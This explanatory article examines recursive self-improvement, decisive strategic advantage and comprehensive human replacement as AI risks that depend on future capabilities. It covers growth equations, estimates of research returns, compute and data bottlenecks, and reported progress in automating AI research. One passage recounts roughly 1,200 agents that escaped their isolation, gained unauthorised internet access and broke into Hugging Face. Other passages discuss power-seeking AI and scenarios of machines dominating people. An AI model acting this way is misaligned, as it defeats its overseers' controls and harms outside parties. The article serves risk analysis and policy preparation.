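# Self-improving AI, decisive strategic advantage and the replacement of humans: three AI risks that depend on future capabilities

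## The three risks and what it means for a risk to depend on capability

Artificial intelligence (AI) already causes measurable harm, from fraud with cloned voices to hiring software that discriminates. Researchers and AI companies also warn of dangers that have not happened and that seem to require far more capable systems than today's. Three dominate the discussion. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help to make better AI systems, which then help more. The fear is that this self-reinforcing progress becomes too fast for anyone to steer. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead so large that its holder, whether a state, a group or an AI system, could completely dominate all others. Comprehensive human replacement is a state in which AI does nearly all economic and institutional work, so that nobody needs human labour or consent any longer.

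For decades, only a few philosophers and computer scientists discussed these risks, but by 2026 they had become central to the field. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) urge governments to prepare now. The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as staff of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. Many experts disagree. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts published expert statements into camps, including a large one that expects AI to automate a great deal of work without overturning the economic or geopolitical order.

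### Where the ideas come from

The argument about self-improvement goes back to the British statistician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design one better still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He also wrote that it would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a condition that later writers have quoted ever since.

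He also thought the explosion would "unquestionably" happen. But Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that it may never happen if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or if the process has to wait for something AI cannot supply.

The same economists credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, with popularising and plausibly coining the phrase "recursive self-improvement". In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) distinguished weak self-improvement from strong. His example of the weak kind is human culture, which grows faster and faster because knowledge makes further knowledge easier to acquire, while the brains that acquire it stay much the same. Self-improvement is strong when it improves the improver itself, as it would if an AI system rewrote the parts of itself that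 do the rewriting. Yudkowsky expected human programmers to do almost all the important work in the early stages of building such a system. In a later stage, the AI would do a significant share of the work, but progress would still depend on the programmers' creativity.

Companies now mean quite different things by self-improving AI. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), an Associated Press explainer in the Los Angeles Times, reports that some companies apply the phrase to any feedback from AI into the improvement of AI models, while others reserve it for a process that runs with no human help. The computer scientist John Thickstun told the reporters that self-improvement in the broad sense has been going on for years, because engineers have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. It is safer to adopt this broad meaning, in which AI systems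 contribute to making better AI systems, which contribute more in turn. This definition leaves open how much humans still do and whether progress speeds up.

Two narrower terms describe the acceleration of AI progress. Cunningham and colleagues use "self-sustaining acceleration" to mean that AI systems are enough to keep AI progress accelerating with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing hardware. Chan and colleagues define an "intelligence explosion" as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. (Economists sometimes reserve the term for growth that becomes infinite in finite time, which is a much stronger claim.) A company can truthfully report recursive self-improvement when neither is happening.

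The term "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) defined it as a level of technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable complete world domination". *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) gives a stricter definition, under which the holder has an effective countermeasure to every move its opponents could make. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that the standard changes over time, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

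Bostrom had self-improving machines in mind when he wrote about decisive strategic advantage. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), a critique of his book, reduces his reasoning to a chain of propositions, including that a system that undergoes an intelligence explosion will probably gain a decisive strategic advantage, and that a system with that advantage will determine the fate of the world. Many people now apply the term to governments. In the survey by Amadori and colleagues, those who expect the first country to build superhuman AI to overpower its rivals also assume that the country's leaders will keep control of the AI; without that assumption, the same scenario leads to machines ruling people.

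The idea of comprehensive human replacement has no single author. The worry that machines will leave people without a function long predates the computer. English textile workers smashed machinery over it in the 1810s, and the economist John Maynard Keynes was writing about "technological unemployment" in 1930. AI broadens this worry. A loom replaces weavers, who can look for other work, and it doesn't affect who governs. Amadori and colleagues describe a path on which people gradually cede control as AI systems replace them in economic, political and social functions. Confusingly, they classify this path under extinction and permanent disempowerment, and use "replacement doctrine" for the milder view that AI will take over many tasks while people remain owners and consumers.

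The political half of the idea matters as much as the economic half. Rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, clerks and taxpayers. Chan and colleagues argue that if AI systems ran the key functions of the state, seizing or keeping power would take less human cooperation. Even a well-fed population could then have no say in how it is governed.

### Capability, spread and likelihood

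These three risks are described as capability-dependent, meaning that the harm cannot occur until AI systems can do something they cannot yet do, however widely people use current systems.

Voice-cloning fraud does not depend on future capabilities. A thief needs a short recording, software that imitates the speaker, and a victim who answers the phone. Existing software is good enough. If ten times as many thieves start using it, many more people will lose money, even if the software does not improve.

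An AI system that designs its successor unaided would have to be more capable than current systems. OpenAI announced an automated "research intern" in September 2026, and Anthropic reports that its Claude model leads part of the company's research. Both work under human direction or supervision, according to the Los Angeles Times. Selling these systems to more customers would not enable either to do the whole job alone.

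Fraud grows with use, so banks and police can count cases, and this year's count is a reasonable guide to next year's. A harm that depends on a future capability produces no cases until that capability arrives, so we can't tell from the lack of cases whether the harm is two years away or will never happen.

Some harms, including comprehensive human replacement, require both a new capability and its wide use. A machine able to do every job replaces nobody until employers and ministries put it to work. Cunningham and colleagues make this distinction for research. They consider research automatable once AI can produce improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost, but they note that humans may keep their research jobs long after that because adoption is slow or blocked by law.

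People also mistake capability-dependent risks for improbable ones, but the term describes a risk's preconditions, not its probability or how far away the missing capability is. A large asteroid could strike the Earth next year without anything about asteroids changing first. That risk is improbable, and astronomers can estimate the odds from the record of past impacts. The uncertainty about AI is of another kind. One person may think it nearly certain that machines will design their own successors by 2030, and another may think it will never happen, yet both can agree that the danger depends on a capability that does not exist today. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) asks for similar care from people who believe in these risks. It argues that many catastrophe scenarios rest on capabilities that nobody has demonstrated, or on social conditions that may never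 arise, and that no one should present them as established forecasts.

The definition is somewhat imprecise, because systems improve by degrees and an existing model can sometimes do new things when engineers give it better tools or more computing time. What counts as "something they cannot yet do" therefore changes, and critics can fairly ask whether all three risks require capabilities that current systems lack.

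### What a harm needs besides capability

An AI system that could do something dangerous may never do it. Sienicki and Sienicki treat capability as one condition among several, alongside autonomy, outside access and weak safeguards, and reject the idea that greater capability by itself makes a system more dangerous. They add that no fixed list of conditions fits every case, since people can do great damage with systems that have hardly any autonomy. For the three risks, capability should be distinguished from access to resources, a motive or tendency, and permission to act.

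Besides capability, the most tangible requirement is access to resources. A system with the skill to design its successor still needs computing hardware to run experiments and train the new model, and that hardware belongs to somebody. Even with a brilliant plan, a system needs more resources than this to dominate the world, including weapons or the means to disable them, money and factories.

The motive behind a risk can come from the machine or from the people around it. A capable AI system might seek power without hatred or ambition, because more resources and continued operation would help it finish almost any task. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that this is possible but deny that every capable AI must behave this way. The other routes require no speculation about machine motives, because people already have motives of their own. A government may want to dominate its rivals, and AI companies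 have a commercial reason to automate their research because, as Chan and colleagues note, success would give them a major edge over competitors.

Permission matters most for comprehensive human replacement, which could happen entirely through authorised decisions. For example, a firm might let AI handle its accounts, then its hiring, then its strategy. People who delegate work may still control it, by keeping the right to decide, a workable alternative, and institutions that can reverse the arrangement. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, the loss of control becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to regain it.

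An incident in July 2026 suggests that these conditions are not independent, and that blocking one of them may not keep working as a system becomes more capable. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, to work on cybersecurity tests in isolation from one another. As Chan and colleagues recount, the agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained unauthorised internet access, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They started with neither access nor permission. They were skilled enough at hacking to gain access, and the lack of permission did not stop them. One break-in is far from world domination, but it is a good reason to expect more capable systems to find more ways around limits on their access.

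### Two ways of measuring progress

If a risk depends on a capability, people need a way to tell how close that capability is. Cunningham and colleagues name two common measures, the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index, and warn that both have flaws.

The time horizon is a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. Its researchers estimate how long a set of tasks, largely in software, would take a skilled person, then have AI systems attempt them. Success tends to fall as tasks get longer. The time horizon is the task length at which a system succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. A system with a time horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, though the system itself may take more or less time. A 50% success rate is a modest standard, lower than most employers would accept from a person.

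The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into a single score for each AI system. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field, produces it because individual tests are useful for comparing systems only for a limited time. New systems soon get nearly everything right on the old tests, and old systems get nearly everything wrong on the new ones. The index jointly estimates how hard each test is and how able each system is. Its scale has no natural zero, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

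Both numbers measure performance on tasks that testers can set and grade, which leaves out much real work. Cunningham and colleagues raise the possibility that AI will get much better at the narrow task of improving AI while improving far less across the broad range of paid work. In that case, a fast-rising score could be an early sign of self-improvement but a misleading sign of human replacement. Neither number measures access, motive or permission, so a high score alone does not prove danger.

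For each risk, we can ask what advance AI would need before the harm could occur, what anyone could observe beforehand, and what preparation requires when no one has yet been harmed and there is no past case to learn from. Chan and colleagues think it would be a mistake to delay preparation until the evidence is in, because legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to build, and an intelligence explosion would move faster than ordinary policymaking.

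## What recursive self-improvement needs in order to accelerate

### The gap in Good's argument

Good argued that machines designing better machines must lead to an explosion, but his argument shows only that each machine is better than the last, not how much better it is or how long the improvement takes. Suppose a machine scores 100 on some scale of ability and designs a successor that scores 110. If the next gain is 5 points, the one after it 2.5, and so on, every machine is better than its designer, but none reaches 120. Good needed a further premise, that the designers' ability grows faster than the difficulty of the work.

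In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that nobody has supported this premise well enough. He is criticizing the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, which the philosopher David Chalmers defended at length in 2010 and Bostrom defended in 2014. Chalmers considered a machine as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse. Reaching that level requires sustained, very fast growth. Thorstad calculates that a thousandfold increase in intelligence would take almost 350 years at 2% a year, and 20 years even if intelligence doubled every two years. In Bostrom's model, the same increase takes less than 18 months.

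Thorstad is doubtful partly because good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending yielded more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator. By the 2000s, it yielded fewer than one. Chipmakers kept doubling the power of their hardware on schedule between 1971 and 2014, but the productivity of their research fell eighteen-fold, and they compensated with far more labour and money.

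These cases do not settle the matter, because new drugs do not carry out pharmaceutical research. If better AI amounts to more and better researchers, the research effort could grow at least as fast as the problems get harder. Whether progress accelerates depends on which of the two grows faster.

Bostrom expressed this contest as a fraction, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", the system's resistance to improvement. *Don't Fear the Reaper* shows that if effort rises with intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises in step with intelligence, growth settles to a constant amount per year, and there is no explosion. Bostrom expected recalcitrance to fall rapidly. Thorstad replies that fifty years of better hardware have brought diminishing gains in machine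 intelligence, which suggests that recalcitrance has been rising, according to a *Summary* of his paper. Nobody has proposed units for effort or recalcitrance, so the fraction can't be used to settle the disagreement.

### The growth equation

Economists have a version of the same contest that they can try to fit to data. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. E is the effective amount of research labour, human or artificial. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is lower, the speed less than doubles because researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, a fixed team adds the same amount to A every month,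 so A's percentage growth rate falls as A grows.

As long as people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, E depends on A. Software that needs half the computing power per AI researcher allows a company to run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Effective labour is then proportional to software quality, so E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this into the equation gives

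dA/dt = k^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, k^λ · A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive, and growth speeds up as the software improves. If λ is smaller, growth slows down. The ratio r = λ/β, which Chan and colleagues call the returns to research effort, therefore has to be above 1 for progress to accelerate.

The step from A to E is simple when software becomes cheaper to run, but harder to justify when software becomes more capable, because one brilliant researcher is not equivalent to a fixed number of average ones. Chan and colleagues assume proportionality in this case too, and admit that the assumption is questionable. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that models based on efficiency describe a "labour explosion" rather than an explosion of intelligence. He considers them something of a lower bound,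 since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

In their worked example, Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which are averages of estimates from three areas of AI research. They assume that software progress now doubles training efficiency in 4.5 months. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. The table compares their example with an invented one in which λ is smaller than β by the same 0.39.

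| Doubling of software quality | λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 (r ≈ 1.39) | λ = 0.62, β = 1.01 (r ≈ 0.61) |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| Second | 3.4 months | 5.9 months |
| Third | 2.6 months | 7.7 months |
| Sixth | 1.2 months | 17 months |
| Ninth | 0.5 months | 39 months |
| All nine together | about 17 months | about 12.5 years |
| Pace at the end | over 10 times the starting pace | under a tenth of the starting pace |

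Both columns begin with fully automated research and the same pace of progress. In the left-hand column, progress that would have taken a year at the starting pace eventually takes about five weeks. In the right-hand column, AI systems still improve themselves and each is better than the last, but progress gradually slows.

The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference between λ and β determines how quickly it does. Halving both exponents would leave r unchanged, but progress would take about 32 months instead of 17 to reach the tenfold pace. The value of 1.40 for λ is also somewhat doubtful. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast, whereas in the original economic model, as Ord describes it, λ is at most 1 because researchers get in each other's way.

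If AI software improved ten times faster, AI as a whole would speed up by less than that, because progress also depends on computing power. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, assumes that half of recent progress came from using more computing power. On that assumption, if computing power stopped growing, a tenfold increase in the pace of software progress would make overall progress about five times as fast as it is today.

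### Estimates of r

The main estimates of r come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which uses historical data from three subfields of AI research. Its central values lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Taken at face value, these imply acceleration after full automation. But the 90% credible intervals, the ranges that contain the true value with 90% probability if the model is right, are very wide. Chan and colleagues report them as 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values below 1, at which progress fades. Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate rests on data and assumptions shakier than most people realise.

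The intervals also leave out errors caused by the method. The most serious one probably makes r look too high. Companies were using more and more computing power during the period the data cover, and some software improvements pay off only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, improves large models much more than small ones. An analyst who credits such gains to research alone will overestimate what research could achieve on a fixed stock of hardware.

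Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case, in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough computing power to exploit them. If a company in that position stopped buying chips, its AI would stop improving, however clever its researchers were. Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more hopeful reading of the evidence, in which researchers concentrated on algorithms for large systems because their systems were getting larger. With fixed hardware, researchers might look for and find different improvements.

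Other errors make r look lower than it is. Most estimates cover only pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, and ignore gains from later training and better tools. If a few outstanding researchers can do what any number of mediocre ones cannot, more capable AI would also add more to research than the equation allows.

The measure of labour could mislead in either direction. Ho and Whitfill count the people who have published papers in a field, which misses people in neighbouring fields whose work also drove progress. A broader count would include people who contributed nothing. These errors affect r only if the numbers of people inside and outside the count grew at different rates.

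Even a perfect historical estimate would have to be extrapolated a long way, because economists have tested equations of this kind on growth of a few per cent a year, far below the rates in the example. And r cannot stay above 1 forever, because software will eventually reach physical and computational limits. Thorstad describes a well-known 1960 model that fitted the accelerating growth of the world's population and projected an infinite population by 2026. In the 2019 projections that Thorstad cites, the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

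The estimates are enough reason to take acceleration seriously, but they are too weak to show that it would happen, and they are even weaker evidence of how long it would last.

### Partial automation and narrow abilities

The derivation of r assumes that AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues give a condition that also covers the period when people and AI share the work. It uses elasticities, which measure how strongly one thing responds to another. If a 1% rise in an input causes a 0.5% rise in an output, the elasticity is 0.5. In their model, A is the efficiency of algorithms, Ȧ (another way of writing dA/dt) is the speed at which it improves, and C is the capability of AI systems. Writing ε(Y, X) for the elasticity of Y with respect to X, progress in algorithms accelerates without outside help when

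ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

The first term measures whether past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. The product measures the feedback loop through AI itself, in which better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI speeds up the search for better algorithms. Suppose the first term is 0.2. If a 1% gain in algorithms raises capability by 1%, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up research by 0.5%, the total is 0.7 and progress fades. If AI becomes twice as helpful to researchers, the total is 1.2 and progress accelerates. By their rough calibration, the loop is still too weak today.

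With full automation, the first term becomes 1 − β and the product becomes λ, so the sum exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, which is the earlier condition. The more general form shows that full automation does not guarantee acceleration and is not strictly required for it. Because the two elasticities in the loop multiply, a low value of either can prevent acceleration. Even if AI speeds up research enormously, research will not accelerate if better algorithms have stopped making AI more capable.

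The C in this condition stands only for the "narrow" capabilities that help to improve algorithms, not the "broad" capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy. An AI company's algorithms could therefore improve faster and faster while its products became only gradually more useful to a hospital or a building firm. Broad capabilities will accelerate too only if gains in algorithms keep improving them, and a lack of suitable training data could prevent that.

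Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, and expect it to favour tasks whose results a computer can check quickly, such as programming and mathematics. The acceleration might broaden, however, if a system optimised only for test scores discovered, for example, a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would be useful for almost every kind of task.

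Other feedback loops run through money. More capable AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips and data, which make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues show that these loops add to the one through algorithms, so together they can accelerate progress even when algorithms alone would not. But the loops through money are slower, because they require building chip factories and data centres.

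### Experiments need computing power

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, which takes computing power, or "compute". Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If a company suddenly gained a million AI researchers but no new chips, the researchers would have to share the existing compute.

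How much this matters depends on whether good thinking can replace experiments. Economists call two inputs substitutes when more of one makes up for a shortage of the other, and complements when each is of little use without the other. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to find out which term fits AI research by fitting two models to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour and compute are substitutes in their baseline model, but complements in the second, which accounts for frontier experiments needing more compute as state-of-the-art AI models grow.

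Data from the same companies and years support opposite conclusions, depending on whether researchers have to run their experiments near full scale. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited evidence suggests that software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow. More efficient algorithms would not remove this obstacle, because they would reduce the compute needed for experiments and frontier models by the same proportion. But researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and more research could improve those predictions.

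Even if labour and compute are complements, progress could speed up a great deal before it reached the limit. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a standard formula in which a number ρ (rho) describes how well one input can replace the other. Negative values mean that they are complements. With ρ at −0.2, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times as fast as today. At that speed, a year of progress at today's rate would take about 12 days.

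The ceiling depends heavily on ρ, though. If labour and compute carry equal weight in the formula, the ceiling is 2^(1/0.2) = 32 when ρ is −0.2, 4 when ρ is −0.5, and 2 when ρ is −1. Epoch AI, which the essay quotes, knows of no good estimate of ρ for AI research. People who expect an explosion and those who expect a modest speed-up may differ only in the value of ρ they assume.

### Learning needs data

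AI systems also need data to learn from. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. Human experts can write demonstrations for a model to imitate, but they may have little to teach a system that already surpasses them.

*Don't Fear the Reaper* derives a general limit from this problem. It treats intelligence as largely a matter of prediction and examines how a system could predict better by changing only itself. The system can calculate more accurately until its calculations are perfect, and faster until it reaches the limit of its hardware. Beyond that, it needs better data, which it has to get from the outside world.

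Companies have since found a partial way around this limit. In mathematics and programming, a model can attempt a problem, check automatically whether the attempt worked, and learn from the result. This method suits AI research fairly well, since a system can change some code, run it, and measure whether the resulting model is better. It is harder to use in biology, where cells take time to grow and laboratory results are noisy and expensive. The shortage of data is therefore a weaker reason to doubt that AI will accelerate AI research than to doubt that it will rapidly become superhuman at everything.

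### Some tasks may resist automation

Suppose AI makes some research tasks instant, people still do the rest, and every project needs every task. Let s be the share of the researchers' time that the automated tasks used to take. A project that took one month now takes 1 − s months, so the team can complete at most 1/(1−s) times as many projects as before. This limit is 2 times if s is 50%, 10 times if it is 90%, and 100 times if it is 99%. Making the AI faster or cheaper does not raise the limit, because the automated tasks already take no time.

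For any fixed s, the gain is also a one-off. Research jumps to a higher speed, and after that its pace depends on how quickly people do their share. For research to keep accelerating, AI has to keep taking over more of the work that people still do. Going from 90% to 99% automation raises the limit tenfold.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds this into a model of AI research made up of many tasks that complement one another. Better technology has two effects in the model. Gains in efficiency provide more AI labour for the same computing power, while gains in capability shrink the share of tasks that only humans can do. Each 1% improvement in technology cuts that share by μ% (mu per cent). If μ were 0.5, a hundredfold improvement would reduce the share to a tenth. If μ were zero, the share would never shrink, and extra AI workers would eventually achieve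 very little. The model leaves out bottlenecks from computing power, so it covers only whether AI labour can replace human labour.

Chan and colleagues cite similar theoretical work, which finds that automating both software and hardware research fast enough could set off explosive growth despite such bottlenecks. They add that nobody has the data to tell which tasks will be hard to automate, or how much those tasks would hold research back. Cunningham and colleagues mention "taste", the judgement of which questions are worth pursuing, as a possible example of such a task.

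Cunningham and colleagues also describe how uneven automation could produce a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose that training a model involves two necessary processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Once that process costs almost nothing, the other accounts for nearly all of the training cost, and improving the first any further makes hardly any difference. Some processes also have little room for improvement. If a piece of code already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as efficient. A company in such a spurt might wrongly conclude that its progress would keep accelerating.

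### Training runs and generation time

Some parts of research take time no matter how much labour is available. Chan and colleagues consider training runs the most important of these, since a run can currently take three months or more. In their worked example, the third doubling of software quality takes only 2.6 months. At that pace, if every improvement required a new three-month run, each new model would have to deliver more than one doubling. By the ninth doubling, each model would have to deliver about six doublings.

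Developers can shorten the wait by training an existing model further instead of starting again. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so AI could progressively speed them up. Nobody knows how much time these approaches could save.

Ord shows that the answer changes what kind of growth is possible. In the example from Chan and colleagues, each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so if nothing intervened, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months. On a graph, software quality would rise towards a vertical line (a vertical asymptote), passing every finite level before the 19 months were up. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects this to happen. But the equation does more than exaggerate, since it treats improvement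 as continuous, as if each gain in AI could contribute to research the moment it occurred.

Real improvement comes in steps. Ord calls the time for one trip round the feedback loop the generation time, and proves that growth reaches a vertical asymptote only if the total improvement is unlimited and the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many trips to fit into a finite period. If the first trip takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on, they all finish within four years. If the trips instead take one year, a half, a third, a quarter, and so on, each is shorter than the last, but the total time still grows without limit, so there is no asymptote.

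However much each AI system improves on the last, ability cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the time between generations keeps shrinking. Suppose that each system builds a successor whose ability equals its own plus the square of its own. If ability starts at 2 and grows continuously at the yearly rate this rule gives, it reaches infinity after six months. With one generation a year, it goes from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million after four years, which is far faster than exponential growth but still finite at every date.

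Ord therefore regards growth that is faster than exponential but has no asymptote as the normal case for a feedback loop that takes time. A system could grow by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and continue that pattern forever without reaching an infinite spike, though it may look as if it is approaching one. An elasticity above 1 today is evidence of acceleration, but it cannot show how the acceleration will end, because that depends on the whole future course of the loop.

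Self-improvement loops differ greatly in length. Replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, designing a better pre-training process takes months, and a system can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds. Ord thinks the very short loops would soon run out of improvements if everything else about the AI stayed the same. He also thinks every loop probably has a minimum length. If so, AI progress might start as exponential growth at human speed, accelerate as automation shortens the loop, settle into a much faster exponential once the loop reaches its minimum length, and finally level off near some ceiling.

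Ord stresses that none of this makes self-improvement safe. Even if automation made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, society would face a decade's worth of AI progress every year.

### How capable the AI would have to be

The argument requires AI that can do AI research, but not Good's ultraintelligent machine, which outdoes everyone at everything. Chan and colleagues say the AI must match a human expert at this research and cost about as much to run as today's systems.

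Chan and colleagues then estimate how large a workforce this would create. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate roughly 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text, such as words or parts of words) a day. In tests of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on work lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that AI companies now employ. They allow for a range from 2 million to 200 million.

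The computing power that expert-level systems need matters as much as their skill. If they needed a thousand times as much to run, the same hardware would support about 20,000 of them, enough for a large research department but far short of a new scientific civilisation. Better software would still enlarge that workforce, but its growth would speed up only if r were above 1 and enough computing power remained for experiments.

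The AI would also need to do almost all of the research work. A system that wrote flawless code but relied on people to choose the experiments and interpret the results would still face the limit of 1/(1−s). To sustain acceleration, AI must either handle those tasks from the start or get steadily better at them, while keeping its costs down. A system with no skill in law, medicine or moving physical objects could still meet that standard.

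## How far the automation of AI research has got

### A rough calibration of the feedback loop

Estimates by Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI does not yet meet their condition for self-sustaining acceleration. To meet it, a model that scores one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had raised its research productivity by about 15%. Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9% per point.

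The 15% is calculated from how scores and research effort change as algorithms improve. Across past models, scores on the index rose by about 6.5 points each time training compute was multiplied by e (about 2.72), and Cunningham and colleagues assume that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. They also estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each been tripling every year, so progress keeps its pace only if effort grows as fast as efficiency. The 6.5 points gained when efficiency is multiplied by e must therefore multiply research effort by e too. This requires each point to add 1/6.5, or about 0.15, to the natural logarithm of research effort, which means increasing effort by roughly 15%.

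The 9% figure is based on a survey of Anthropic's engineers. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its programming tool Claude Code in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster, and one influential study from that year found that it slowed them down. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. Meeting the threshold would have taken nearly a twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

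Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Even if it were accurate, research as a whole would gain less than the engineers do, because it also needs computing power. METR (2026) surveyed technical workers about how much AI had increased their speed and the value of their work around March 2026, and the answers suggested a gain of 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over 16 points would average only about 4% per point. But this average probably understates the latest gains, since recent models have helped researchers much more than early ones did.

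The 15% threshold is also uncertain. Published estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency range from threefold to tenfold. If the true figure were tenfold and research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and the 9% estimate would exceed it. But research effort may now be growing faster, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. The companies do not publish how they divide their research budgets, so outsiders cannot work out the correct threshold. Comparing 9% with 15% therefore provides only weak evidence that the loop is below the threshold.

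### What the developers report

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. This figure doesn't measure who decided what to build or whether the code worked. Anthropic's engineers also merge about eight times as many lines a day as in 2024, but the company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, according to the technology news site The Decoder. When Anthropic surveyed 130 employees in March 2026, their median estimate was that its Mythos Preview model increased their output fourfold. The company suspects the true increase is somewhat lower.

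The company's R&D Automation Index is more relevant to the acceleration argument. It gives the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision, which rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure needs independent confirmation.

Even if the 26% figure is taken at face value, Claude leading that share of the work would not by itself speed up research very much. If the index measures shares of researchers' time, the work Claude leads takes people no time, and Claude gives no help with the rest, then by the formula for partial automation research could go at most 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. Any larger gain would have to come from Claude's help with work that people still lead.

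There is some evidence that AI is improving at the judgement calls too. Anthropic compared the decisions that Claude and human researchers made at points in real AI research. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models released in 2025.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced a "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. The label suggests more independence than OpenAI's own data support, since a person had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully.

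None of these figures shows whether AI itself is improving faster. In September, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical document released with the model. The speed-up reported in the card was 1.5 times or more, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The figure in the card for a later model, Haiku 5.5, was 1.7 times.

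### METR's investigation of Anthropic

Staff from METR, an outside group, then spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They studied internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

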